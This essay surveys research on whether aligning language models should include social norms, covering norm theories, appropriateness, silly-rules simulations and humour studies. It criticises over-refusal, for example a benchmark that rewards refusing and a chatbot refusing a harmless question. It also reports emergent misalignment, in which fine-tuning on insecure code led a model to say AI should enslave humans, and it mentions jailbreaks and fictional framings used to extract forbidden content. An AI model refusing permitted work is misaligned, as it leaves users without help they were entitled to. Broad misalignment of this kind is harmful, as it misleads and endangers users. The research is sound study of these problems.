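# Aligning language models with social norms, beyond refusing harm and getting facts right

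## What alignment has usually covered and what social norms are

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Alignment is the work of getting such a model to behave as people want it to. For language models, that has mostly meant being useful, refusing to help with dangerous acts, and getting facts right. People expect more of one another, such as knowing which jokes suit a funeral, how bluntly to criticise a colleague's draft, and when a friend wants comfort rather than advice. These expectations are social norms, and they vary from one setting to another. People disagree about whether alignment should include them, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how developers shape a model's behaviour and what a social norm is.

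### How a model comes to behave as it does

Training starts with very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet and books. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the training program computes a penalty from the probability the model gave the word that actually came next. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*). A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty.

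A model learns a great deal about manners this way, but it doesn't learn to follow any particular set of them. Web text mixes the writing of many groups with different norms, as Peng and colleagues point out, and some of those writers break norms on purpose. Stories also include characters who behave badly. A model that can only continue text will tend to match the tone of what it is given, whether that is a courteous letter or an abusive thread.

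Developers next fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Preference training follows. People or other models judge which of two replies to the same request is better, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of reply that wins. Unlike examples, these comparisons also show the model what to avoid. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, found that learning from comparisons clearly beat imitating examples on tasks where answers range from worse to better, such as summarising a text, but made little difference where an answer simply passes or fails. Tact seems closer to summarising, since one reply can be a little kinder than another, or a little too familiar.

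Developers, deployers and users can all shape a model's conduct after training. The developer, the company that trains the model, often sells access to a deployer, who builds a service on it. Either can place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. An early study by Askell and colleagues showed how much such text can influence a model. They used 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, to prompt models that had only been trained to predict text. None of the conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often steered away from harmful behaviour. Users can also shape the model's conduct by asking for a blunter tone or setting up a game.

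A user's choice of service also indicates what they expect from a model. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, imagine a phone with two icons, one for technical support and one for comedy writing. Both open the same model, which can do either job from either icon, but a user who opens the comedy app has weak grounds for complaining about a joke.

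### Helpful, honest, harmless

In the 2021 Anthropic paper, Askell and colleagues also gave a short definition of alignment that is often repeated. They called a model aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless", words they chose because they are simple and memorable. A helpful model attempts the task efficiently and asks for details it lacks. An honest model gives accurate information and expresses only as much confidence as its track record justifies. A harmless model avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely declines to help build a bomb.

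Askell and colleagues included social norms in their notes to this formula from the start. They wrote that helpfulness includes responding with "appropriate levels of sensitivity, insight, and discretion", and that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures and depends on the request, who is using the assistant, and the time and place. They did not work out how much discretion is appropriate in which situations. They left that to whoever deploys the model, who must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

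Some other early work defined alignment much more narrowly. Peng and colleagues described value alignment as the idea that an agent cannot perform actions that harm humans. *TRUSTGPT* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests for eight chatbots of the time, later used refusal as a score.

Huang and colleagues used Social Chemistry 101, a collection of short descriptions of everyday behaviour that crowd workers had judged good, okay or wrong. In one task, the chatbot had to pick the right judgement. In the other, the researchers prompted it to contradict the judgement by saying something toxic about behaviour people had called good, or something benign about behaviour they had called wrong. They then measured the share of these prompts that each chatbot declined to answer, and treated a higher share as closer agreement with human values. No chatbot got above 0.7, and they concluded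 that most performed poorly.

It is sensible for a chatbot to decline to heap abuse on someone who has done a kindness, but the other half of the task is odder. If the behaviour is forgetting a friend's birthday, a chatbot that replied "It happens, ring her tonight" would lose a mark, and one that replied with a stock disclaimer about being an AI would gain one, though most people would think the disclaimer ruder. The count rewards over-refusal, which means refusing or blunting a request that was acceptable in its context, instead of detecting it. A chatbot that declined every prompt would get a perfect score.

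Huang and colleagues noticed a related difficulty in the judging task. Without context, people differ over whether being angry at one's family for behaving inappropriately is wrong or merely okay. Instead of supplying the context, they reported a lenient score alongside the strict one. The lenient score accepts "it's okay" as an answer whatever the crowd workers had decided. ChatGPT scored above 0.9 on this measure, but so would a program that answered "it's okay" every time.

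### Norms, conventions and sanctions

In everyday speech, people use "norm" for anything usual. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define it more strictly, using two simpler ideas.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, whether or not anyone enforces it. For example, English speakers say "hello" when they answer the phone. Another word would work just as well, and if everyone else switched to it, each speaker would have a reason to switch too. A sanction is any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval. Praise and a honk of the horn both count, although the word usually suggests punishment. A sanction need not reach the person it concerns. When friends grumble to one another about something a president did, they learn what their circle expects of presidents, even though the president never hears them.

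A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group upholds by generally shared approval and disapproval. Some patterns are both conventions and norms, such as driving on the correct side of the road. People do it because others do, and they strongly disapprove of anyone who does not. The matching sizes of nuts and bolts are a convention but not a norm, because people don't disapprove of an odd-sized bolt, even though it doesn't fit. People admire good carpentry, but carpenters repeat its techniques because the joints hold, so approval is not what upholds the practice.

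The phrase "generally shared" matters in this definition because Leibo and colleagues use "norm" only for rules that bind strangers. What is appropriate between friends or relatives depends more on their history with each other, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner.

An explicit norm is one that people can state as a rule, such as a law or a proverb. An implicit norm is one that people recognise in particular cases but cannot state as one agreed rule. Nearly everyone can tell when a stranger is standing too close, but hardly anyone could give the correct distance. That distance also differs by country. In a study that Leibo and colleagues cite, Japanese speakers sat farther apart in conversation than Americans, who sat farther apart than Venezuelans. Similarly, where tipping is customary, leaving nothing is plainly wrong, but the right amount varies with the restaurant, the service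 and the city. Explicit and implicit norms can also conflict, as when the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but other drivers expect 75.

### Bicchieri's definition: what people expect of each other

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by people's beliefs rather than by approval and disapproval. Under her 2006 definition, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people who follow a norm hold two expectations. They believe that enough others in the relevant group follow it in the same type of situation, and that enough others expect them to follow it too, whether or not those others are ready to punish a breach. Their wish to comply depends on these beliefs and can disappear if the beliefs do.

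In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) distinguishes social norms, which people follow only if they expect others to, from moral norms, which they follow whatever others do. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, but few people would accept the same excuse from a soldier who had killed prisoners because his comrades were doing it.

Her definition also explains how a norm can persist after people stop supporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A developer who wants to learn a norm therefore has to know whether the data record what people themselves approve of or what they think others approve of.

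The two definitions differ on whether a norm requires sanctions. Leibo and colleagues hold that it does, while Bicchieri treats sanctions as optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports her with the observation that people often comply when nobody could catch them. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Leibo's notion of a sanction includes even a passing remark or a bit of gossip about somebody else. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, the philosopher John Lawless thinks it a mistake to define norms by individuals' attitudes at all, because that makes the attitudes more basic than the norms. For anyone working on language models, the choice of definition partly determines what evidence to collect. Researchers can ask about Bicchieri's expectations in a survey, whereas they can look for signs of approval and disapproval in what people write and do.

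### Five properties of appropriate behaviour

Appropriateness is a judgment about whether an act, or a reply to a request, is acceptable in a particular situation. Norms and personal history together produce that judgment. Leibo and colleagues list five properties that any account of appropriateness has to explain.

What social norms allow depends on the roles of the people involved, the situation, and the culture. For example, a man may joke about his own father's failings, but a friend who agrees too heartily has overstepped.

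A social norm is arbitrary in the sense that a group could have settled on something else. Mourners in many places wear black, but with a different history they might wear another colour. Arbitrary norms can still be important to people. Leibo and colleagues describe a group of religious dissenters who accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers they used to make the sign of the cross.

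Acting appropriately is usually automatic. For example, people lower their voices indoors without deciding to. They deliberate when a situation is unfamiliar. In an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, a traveller stuck overnight in Tokyo would like to call a former classmate who lives there, but can't work out whether the call would be welcome or whether not calling would be a slight.

Standards also change, sometimes suddenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lighting a cigarette in public without asking, which was once ordinary but has become unacceptable. In one experiment, once the minority using a new convention grew past about a quarter of the group, everyone else adopted it. Other norms last for generations, including some harmful ones.

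Finally, sanctions maintain appropriate behaviour. For example, someone in a bar hears an acquaintance use an ethnic slur and tells him off, whether or not she belongs to the group he insulted. Bystanders sanction people far more often than victims do. Even children of two and three will object when someone breaks a rule they have seen used only once.

### Holding the reply fixed and changing the context

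Some notation helps compare manners with the older concerns of alignment. Let x be a request, y a reply and c the context, meaning who is speaking to whom, in what role, place and application, for what purpose, and with what shared history. Let A(x, y, c) be 1 if the reply is acceptable in that context and 0 if it is not. The examples below keep x and y fixed and change only c. The verdicts are illustrations, and the apps are taken from examples in Leibo and colleagues.

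| Request and reply | Comedy-writing app | Technical-support app | Kindergarten teaching app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Sydney" | 0, except in a sketch about a hopeless quiz contestant | 0 | 0 |
| Asked how to build a bomb, the model gives working instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asked to liven up a complaint about a printer, the model adds swearing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

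Giving the wrong capital is unacceptable nearly everywhere, and a developer can mark it wrong without knowing much about the conversation. Giving bomb instructions is unacceptable in all three columns, which fits Bicchieri's point that allegiance to a norm against grave harm does not depend on what others do. Only the verdict on swearing changes because of the setting alone.

If a reply is acceptable in a share p of contexts, the chance that its acceptability differs between two contexts picked at random is 2p(1 − p). This is about 2 per cent for a reply that is acceptable in one context out of a hundred, and 50 per cent for one that is acceptable in half of them. In the second case, a test that leaves out the context can do no better than a coin toss. The figure depends on which contexts one counts and how often each arises, so it is useful for sorting cases but not for measuring them.

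The borders between accuracy, severe harm and manners are blurry. Leibo and colleagues note that it may be wrong to raise a difficult topic with someone who is sad, frightened or in pain, so an accurate but grim medical prognosis may be unacceptable at that moment. Whether content is harmful also depends on the setting. A writing assistant for fantasy games needs to describe violence that would be inappropriate in a kindergarten. The sounds that make up a slur are arbitrary, but using one is still a serious wrong.

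The hardest cases are those in which a group approves of the harm itself. Bicchieri discusses honour killing, the murder of a woman by relatives who believe she has disgraced the family. It meets her definition of a social norm because neighbours expect it and ridicule and shun a family that refuses. Leibo and colleagues also concede that whole societies once treated slavery as appropriate. A(x, y, c) therefore represents what people in a context accept, and a developer who knew its value for every reply would still have to decide when a model should go along with them.

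## Whether social norms belong in alignment

People who argue about whether language models should learn manners are often answering different questions. One is whether following social norms counts as "alignment". Another is how much priority it deserves, because a researcher who spends a month on tact does not spend it on preventing severe harm. People also disagree about who should do the work, since a developer could leave manners to deployers and users. An answer to one question doesn't settle the others, so someone might agree that tact is part of alignment and still want every spare researcher working to prevent biological weapons attacks. Leibo and colleagues, who want AI systems to follow norms closely, think the word "alignment" is a hindrance.

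### Good conversation differs between domains

Early efforts to align chatbots focused on removing harms such as hateful speech and stereotypes. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that a developer could remove such faults one at a time without settling what good speech is. The paper begins with pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. The philosopher Paul Grice treated conversation as a joint effort in which speakers should give enough information for the purpose but not much more, say only what they have grounds to believe, stay relevant, and be clear. These maxims apply almost anywhere, but how to meet them depends on the setting. A journal article needs citations and precise terms, a school textbook on the same subject can simplify, and two scientists talking informally may trade untested hunches.

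Purposes differ even more outside science. Public political debate has to let people who disagree cooperate, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put civility at its centre. They attribute the outcry over the chatbot Tay to a breach of civility. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day in 2016 after it posted obscene and inflammatory messages. Fiction aims at originality, and writers often achieve it by breaking rules that a scientist or a politician ought to keep.

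The standard also depends on the kind of utterance. A statement about the weather is good if it is true, but a promise is good only if the speaker keeps it. A chatbot should not promise to help with a broken bicycle if it has no way to do so. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of chatbots that express feelings, but they accept that a therapy program might say "I'm sorry to hear that" if saying so helps the patient and the patient knows what kind of system is replying.

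This argument is stronger than a plea for politeness because it also applies to honesty. A developer who wants an honest model has to know whether a user wants a textbook simplification or a claim fit for a journal, and whether a false statement comes from a character in a story. *In conversation with AI* (2022), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary of their paper, concludes that there is "no one-size-fits-all account of language-model alignment". They offer less guidance on finer points of manners. Their three domains are deliberate simplifications, they consider only English, and they note that political satire belongs to two domains.

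In *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) treat conversational alignment as a separate goal from ethical alignment. They set out eleven criteria for it, including that a model should keep track of what both parties take for granted, repair misunderstandings, and let users ask what it has assumed about the context. They also say that ethical principles should not disproportionately impair communication. They consider conversational alignment a safety matter as well, because a misunderstanding in health care, legal advice or crisis response can hurt someone.

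Sterken and Kirkpatrick also borrow the idea of context collapse from media research. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael spoke differently to Black and white audiences until radio and television put him in front of both at once, and he had to settle on one way of speaking. They argue that training a model on one fixed set of values has a similar effect. A professor jokes at the conference dinner and is formal in the keynote, whereas a model trained to be neutral everywhere might refuse to joke at either. Some of their examples are out of date. They wrote that a user could not make a model sarcastic without a jailbreak, a trick for getting round its safeguards, but current chatbots will be sarcastic on request. It is still unclear which tone a model should use when nobody has specified one.

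### Safe replies that are still bad

Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, object to using safety as the only standard for what a chatbot may say. A safety rule separates safe replies from unsafe ones, but it can't be used to rank the safe ones. If a user mentions grieving for a grandmother who has just died, a chatbot can end the conversation without saying anything unsafe, but people would think a person who did the same was insensitive or rude.

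They also worry about what they call "milquetoasting", after Casper Milquetoast, a timid comic-strip character. A developer who keeps adding restrictions ends up with a chatbot that offends nobody and is of little use. In their example, ChatGPT refused to say what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would have.

Kempt and colleagues propose judging replies by three kinds of appropriateness. Technical-discursive appropriateness covers the rules that make conversation possible, such as not contradicting oneself. Social appropriateness varies between cultures. For example, "How are you?" is part of a greeting in the United States, while in Germany it usually gets a sincere answer. Moral appropriateness covers what people owe to anyone they talk to, including some sensitivity to the other person's needs. Under this division, the case for comforting a bereaved user is moral,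 so it would hold even in a culture with different rules about condolence.

They acknowledge that users can exploit their proposal, because what is appropriate depends on context and users can invent a context. A user who wants something forbidden can ask for it as part of a story, and a model that adjusts its standards for fiction may provide it. Flat refusal is cruder but harder to exploit this way.

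### Living together without agreeing

Leibo and colleagues start from politics instead of conversation. They think people go on disagreeing about fundamental matters, and that norms, courts and legislatures keep those disagreements from escalating. Small courtesies also help. In many settings it is impolite to bring up politics, which saves people from quarrels they would not settle anyway. Alignment researchers, in their view, tend to assume instead that people share some goal underneath their disagreements, which an AI system could discover and serve.

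Any decision about a widely used model will please some groups and disappoint others. Leibo and colleagues want the disappointed groups to stay engaged with society, and doubt that one standard of behaviour can achieve this. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, a shorter essay by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, argues that a single standard will be too strict in some domains and too permissive in others. A designer who does not know whether the user is in a library or a casino will choose a tone bland enough for the library, which will be too bland for someone who wants sympathy or a lively exchange of ideas.

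Leibo and colleagues consider over-refusal inappropriate behaviour, much as swearing at a kindergarten would be. On this view, a developer who is unsure can't assume that training the model to refuse more is the cautious option. One can accept this without sharing their view that deep disagreement will last indefinitely, because even people who expect eventual agreement have to use these models in the meantime.

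### What arbitrary rules are good for

Some norms prevent obvious harm, but many don't seem to. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it does not. By this definition, a speed limit is important and a dress code is silly. The paper stresses that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

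Their example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine foraging trips. The men used nine of those arrows. Most of this work doesn't help them hunt, but the others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. An AI system that learned arrow-making from the Awá and kept only the useful steps would break their norms.

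Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out why groups might have such rules. Group members meet in random pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander, while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members, called punishers, always punish violations when they are bystanders, and signaling that they will do so slightly reduces their payoff. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's payoff is unaffected.

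If a share θ of members are punishers, a victim's average payoff under an important rule is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1, before subtracting the payoff lost to signalling. Belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than about half its members are punishers. Members don't know θ, so they estimate it from experience. Someone who starts with an estimate of one half, equivalent to having seen one punisher and one non-punisher, and then meets eight punishers in ten interactions will raise the estimate to 9/12, or 0.75. Silly rules help members estimate θ because they show whether others are willing to punish when nothing is at stake.

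Let d be the share of interactions that involve silly rules. These interactions are added to the important ones, so members have 1/(1 − d) interactions for every important one. That is one interaction if d is 0 and twenty if d is 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if signalling does not lower payoffs, members' uncertainty about θ stops mattering as d approaches 1.

They then simulated groups of 100 members, running 1,000 groups at each of 40 values of d from 0 to 0.95. When signalling reduced a punisher's payoff by 0.02 per interaction, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly and those with the fewest survived. This is unsurprising, since at a d of 0.95 signalling would reduce a punisher's payoff by 0.4 for every important interaction. When signalling reduced payoffs by less, the groups with many silly rules did better. They kept more of their members when punishers only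 seemed to have become too rare, and they broke up sooner when punishers really had, which also benefited their members.

In those simulations the members knew the rules from the start. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) brought the idea to reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their programs gathered berries in a simulated world where one kind was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so a program could not easily tell which berry was responsible. The programs learned to avoid the poison better when eating it was taboo and others punished it. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, raised the group's returns further because it gave the programs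 more practice at enforcement, which they learned before they learned to comply.

These results give a developer some reason to take arbitrary norms seriously. If an AI system breaks a minor norm in public and nobody objects, onlookers learn that enforcement has weakened, and they may rely less on the norms that protect them. But the simulations used very simple agents, and the benefit depended on the silly rules placing little burden on those agents. The simulations also don't show that an AI system has to follow a norm itself, since people could exempt it, as they exempt tourists and small children.

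A language model would also have to tell a norm from a habit, and Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading the Room* that language models do this badly. They made up 48 rules, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". A small model discussed difficult exam questions with two others that followed a rule it had not been told. Whenever it broke the rule, the other two answered only "No response."

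A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the researchers used a frontier model. Adding a component designed to work out norms helped, though unevenly. When the established models also had habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too. In one case the real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer treated that symbol, another symbol and two irrelevant words as required in every message. Penalising the unnecessary copying did not stop it. Invented rules are a hard test because a model can't draw on anything it has read, so the result is weak evidence about familiar norms such as those for funerals. It suggests that a model will struggle with the most local silly rules.

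### Whether bad conduct spreads

Another argument is that a model may not learn manners separately from everything else. If training on small breaches of manners makes a model behave worse in general, even a developer who cares only about severe harm should care about such breaches.

The best-known evidence for such spread comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. In another version of the training examples, the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared.

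Hiding a security flaw is much worse than bad manners, however. Two informal experiments posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025 tested milder behavior. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* fine-tuned a model on harmless answers full of references to excrement, and the model then gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* used answers that contained swearing. Such a model is hard to score, because if a grader takes coarse language as a sign of bad intent, the model will look misaligned even when its advice is good.

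There is good evidence that the effects of training on serious misconduct can spread to other behaviour, but only weak evidence that the effects of training on rudeness can. None of these experiments taught a model better manners and checked whether it became less willing to do serious harm. A developer would want that result before spending a safety budget on teaching manners. A deployer who fine-tunes a model to be crude for a comedy app would be wise to test its behaviour on other subjects too. The security-class result also suggests making it clear in the training examples that the user wants crude jokes.

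### What the word should cover

The simplest objection to broadening alignment is that a modest version is enough. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes two conceptions of alignment. The minimalist one ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist one seeks the best set of values for a whole society or the world. Millière (*The Alignment Problem in Context*, 2023) thinks the minimalist conception is adequate for language models. On this view, developers need only a fairly simple set of norms that most people would accept and that rules out clearly unsafe or unreliable behaviour.

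Millière includes norms of civility even in a minimal conception of alignment, because language models produce speech and should at least follow its basic norms. Gabriel thinks we may eventually have to go beyond the minimum, since a system could be safe and reliable and still be far from what people want. Local manners don't fit neatly into either the minimal conception or one that aims for the best values. A developer can let a comedy app swear without claiming to know the best values for the world. The minimalist objection is therefore a good reason not to look for one ideal code of manners, but a weaker reason not to follow the different codes people already have.

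Others fear that the word "alignment" will lose its meaning. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) quotes a joke by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that alignment now covers "all of AI, all of ML [machine learning], and the entire history of technology". It also quotes Gilbert's remark that the sensible kind of alignment is just human-centred computing, the established study of how to design computers around people.

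This concern has some merit. A company that uses "alignment" for both preventing severe harm and following social norms could present a friendlier tone as progress on alignment, and readers might think its models had become less dangerous. Reporting the two separately would address this. Someone who wants to reserve "alignment" for severe harm can call the broader work "conversational alignment" or "appropriateness", and the arguments for doing it would still apply.

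### Whether it deserves the effort

In many cases, manners seem to be a matter of product quality that safety researchers can leave to companies, which already have commercial reasons to make a chatbot pleasant. If a technical-support chatbot is stiff, customers will notice and complain, and the company can fix it. Commercial incentives work less well when users can't tell that a reply was bad, or when they like it for the wrong reasons. A person in crisis may not recognise that a model has misread a remark, and a company can profit from sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. Sterken and Kirkpatrick's concern about health care and crisis response applies to cases like these, but not to all routine technical writing.

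It is harder to answer the objection that effort is scarce and should go to more serious risks. One reader of the essay by Leibo and colleagues expected AI systems that far surpass people to be acting on their own before 2028, and thought a discussion of polite chatbots was "missing the point rather badly". Leibo and colleagues replied that rudeness is only the most common sign today of a system acting wrongly for its context. As people give AI systems more decisions to make, the same kind of failure could do much greater harm.

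In their longer paper, Leibo and colleagues go further and argue that the debate over extinction is really about how to divide resources now, and that a community that prioritizes preventing extinction is expressing its own values. They say society can tolerate those values without being obliged to invest in them.

Neither reply settles how to spend next year's budget. A clumsy joke and a disastrous decision by an AI system may both be failures to respect context, but it doesn't follow that work on jokes will prevent disasters. And people who think extinction is likely can reasonably want more money spent on preventing it, even if their values are peculiar to their community. The objection is strongest where work on manners would use the same researchers and training runs as work on severe harm. It is weak when a deployer asks its own designers to improve a chatbot's tone, since they probably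 wouldn't have worked on catastrophic risk anyway.

### Whether developers should decide

Even if aligning models with social norms is worth doing, developers may be the wrong people to do it. Kempt and colleagues warn that preference training gives chatbots a particular cultural stance, close to what is acceptable in American corporations. People who talk to these chatbots every day may pick up the same habits and expect them of one another. Gabriel worries more broadly that some people will impose their views on everyone else.

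A developer can't avoid setting social norms by doing nothing, because a model always has some tone. Varshney and colleagues point out that common alignment methods already produce one set of values for every setting, and that studies find a bias towards dominant cultures. Kempt and colleagues want companies to publish the social norms they train into their chatbots and open them to public debate. Leibo and colleagues would let communities and deployers set many of the norms themselves. Both proposals limit the developer's power, but the developer still chooses the default tone and decides how far others can change it.

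Some norms are also unjust. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Babcock and others showing that women are asked to do unrewarding tasks more often than men, and more often volunteer or agree to do them. If a manager asks a model who should take the minutes and the model follows the office's usual practice, it might suggest a woman each time, and perhaps nobody would object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a similar warning about civility, which in some societies includes elaborate displays of deference to people of higher caste or rank. They want models to follow conventions of civility that really express respect, and they want people to examine norms critically before building them into machines.

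The same problem arises with atrocities. Another reader of the quilt essay said that some things are simply atrocities, and that one should oppose a community that considers them part of its culture rather than seek a compromise. In the essay, Leibo and colleagues do say that peaceful coexistence often depends on widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, although they regard these condemnations as practical principles rather than timeless truths.

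That is enough to rule out war crimes, but it does not help much with the minutes. Gabriel argues more generally that data about what people do or believe cannot show what they ought to do, since they may be mistaken. Whoever decides which norms a model follows therefore has to make a moral judgement as well as a factual one. A developer that trains a model to copy whatever a group approves of is also making a moral judgement, and probably a poor one.

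### Choosing how far to go

Varshney and colleagues at IBM Research offer a classification that lets us decide separately whether different social norms belong in alignment. They classify alignment by what a model should learn, how long and how widely it applies, and whom it is for. A model can learn knowledge, skills or behaviours. Each can be general, which they call semantic, or bound to a time, place or other context, which they call episodic. The table gives an example of each combination. The examples are theirs, except those in the skills row, which were added here for illustration.

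| What the model learns | General | Bound to a context |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Who is in the building right now |
| Skills | Summarising an email | Summarising it in the format that one office uses |
| Behaviours | Not stealing | Getting a manager's approval before booking a flight |

The audience can be one person, a small group, a community or everyone. Three kinds of learning, two durations and four audiences give 24 combinations. According to Varshney and colleagues, most research addresses only one of these, general behaviours for everyone.

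They count politeness and respect for social norms among behaviours, but the norms in this report rarely apply to everyone in every setting. Some depend on the context and the community of users, such as whether a comedy app may swear, and others on the context and a single person, such as how bluntly an assistant may criticise one writer's drafts. A developer could train a few general behaviours for everyone, such as refusing to help build a bomb, and leave the rest to deployers. It could also train the model to follow whatever reasonable norms a deployer describes. That would take more work, but far less than teaching the model the manners of every community in advance.

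The choice also affects the method. Developers can fine-tune a model for general behaviours before they release it. Context-bound behaviours have to change while people are using the model, which may require small add-on components that a deployer can switch in and out. When the audience is one person or a small group, they can also adapt to the model.

To show why scope matters, Varshney and colleagues imagine a mental health counselling system for the United States and China. In the United States it would offer individual, open discussion, and in China it would put more weight on family, community and social harmony. The example also shows that a scope can easily be too wide. A system that assumed families should be involved would badly serve a Chinese student who wants to hide an illness from her parents, and one that assumed individual discussion would badly serve an American who wants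 his family there.

Varshney and colleagues suggest narrowing the scope until few conflicts of value remain. This should work for email formats and swearing. It could fail badly for a small community whose members all approve of something terrible, because their agreement would make the scope look like a good one. The families and neighbours in Bicchieri's discussion of honour killing, for example, may disagree very little among themselves. A developer using this scheme would therefore still need limits that apply in every scope, and would have to justify them by something other than local agreement.

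## Humour as a test case

Jokes are a hard case for aligning language models with social norms, because many jokes work by breaking one. A developer loses almost nothing of value by training a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but a model that never wrote anything rude, unfair or untrue about anybody would be little help with a wedding speech. Humour is also easier to study than most kinds of tact, and researchers have tested it with professional comedians, a public contest and thousands of rounds of a party game.

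### Wrong and harmless at once

In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) proposed that people find something funny when they see it as both a violation and benign at the same time. A violation is anything that threatens a person's sense of how the world ought to be. Tickling fits the theory because it is a mock attack, and people seldom laugh if the attacker seems serious. A violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, the listener doesn't care much about the broken norm, or the violation feels distant.

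McGraw and Warren tested this in five experiments. In the first, 66 people read pairs of short stories. In one pair, a dying father tells his son to do whatever he wants with his remains, and the son either buries the ashes or snorts them. Across four such pairs, people reported laughing at 44 per cent of the versions with a violation and 5 per cent of the others. In the second experiment, an assistant watched people's faces while they read about the ashes. Among those who could see the son's behaviour as both wrong and not wrong, 44 per cent smiled or laughed, compared with 13 per cent of everyone else.

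In another experiment, students read about a church that raffled off a Hummer, a large and showy car, to attract members. The story amused 92 per cent of those who never went to church and 62 per cent of churchgoers. Only 39 students read the church version, so this is modest evidence. A credit union's raffle of the same car amused 56 per cent of the students who read about it, and McGraw and Warren suspect that some of them were laughing at the car's name.

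If the theory is right, a filter that removes every violation also removes the joke. A son burying his father's ashes offends nobody, but hardly anyone finds it funny. Removing only the harmful violations is difficult because the words alone often don't show which ones are harmful.

Kant and Norman (2019), in *You Must Be Joking!*, point out that the theory mostly describes one person reacting to one joke, whereas a real joke has a teller and a listener, who may differ in rank and culture. A joke about blind people may seem kinder if the listener knows the teller has been close to someone blind. They cite a survey in which people were more likely to regard a sexual or sexist joke as harassment if it came from a manager than from a coworker. Timing matters too. Someone who stubbed a toe yesterday may enjoy a joke about it, but if someone was hit by a car, it is probably better to wait a few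 years before joking about it.

### The joke about the atom

Puns are a serious problem for the theory. In *Are Benign Violations Necessary for Humor?*, Earleywine and Mankoff had 487 students rate eight short texts from 0 to 3 for how funny, how wrong and how "not wrong" they were. Four were stories from McGraw and Warren's experiments. One of the new texts was a joke about an atom that thinks it has lost an electron. Another atom asks if it is sure, and the first replies, "Yes, I'm positive!"

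The atom joke had the highest average funniness score, 1.49, and an average wrongness score of only 0.07. The 461 students who saw nothing wrong with it rated it 1.51 for funniness on average, and rated McGraw and Warren's four stories 0.64. Earleywine and Mankoff conclude that a benign violation is enough to make something funny, but a text can be funny without one.

McGraw and Warren had already counted puns as violations of a language convention, and a student who reads the word "wrong" may think only of morals. That reply defends the theory but makes it harder to test, because if every surprising use of a word is a violation, it is hard to imagine a joke that would count against it. The theory is more convincing for teasing, satire and dark humour, where somebody could be hurt. A model that avoids all offence can therefore still be funny if it sticks to wordplay, but it will struggle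 to tease anyone.

### Twenty comedians in 2023

Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, asked 20 professional comedians what chatbots were like to work with. All of them already used AI in their work. Ten met at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and the other ten joined one of three online workshops. Each workshop lasted three hours, and each comedian received £300.

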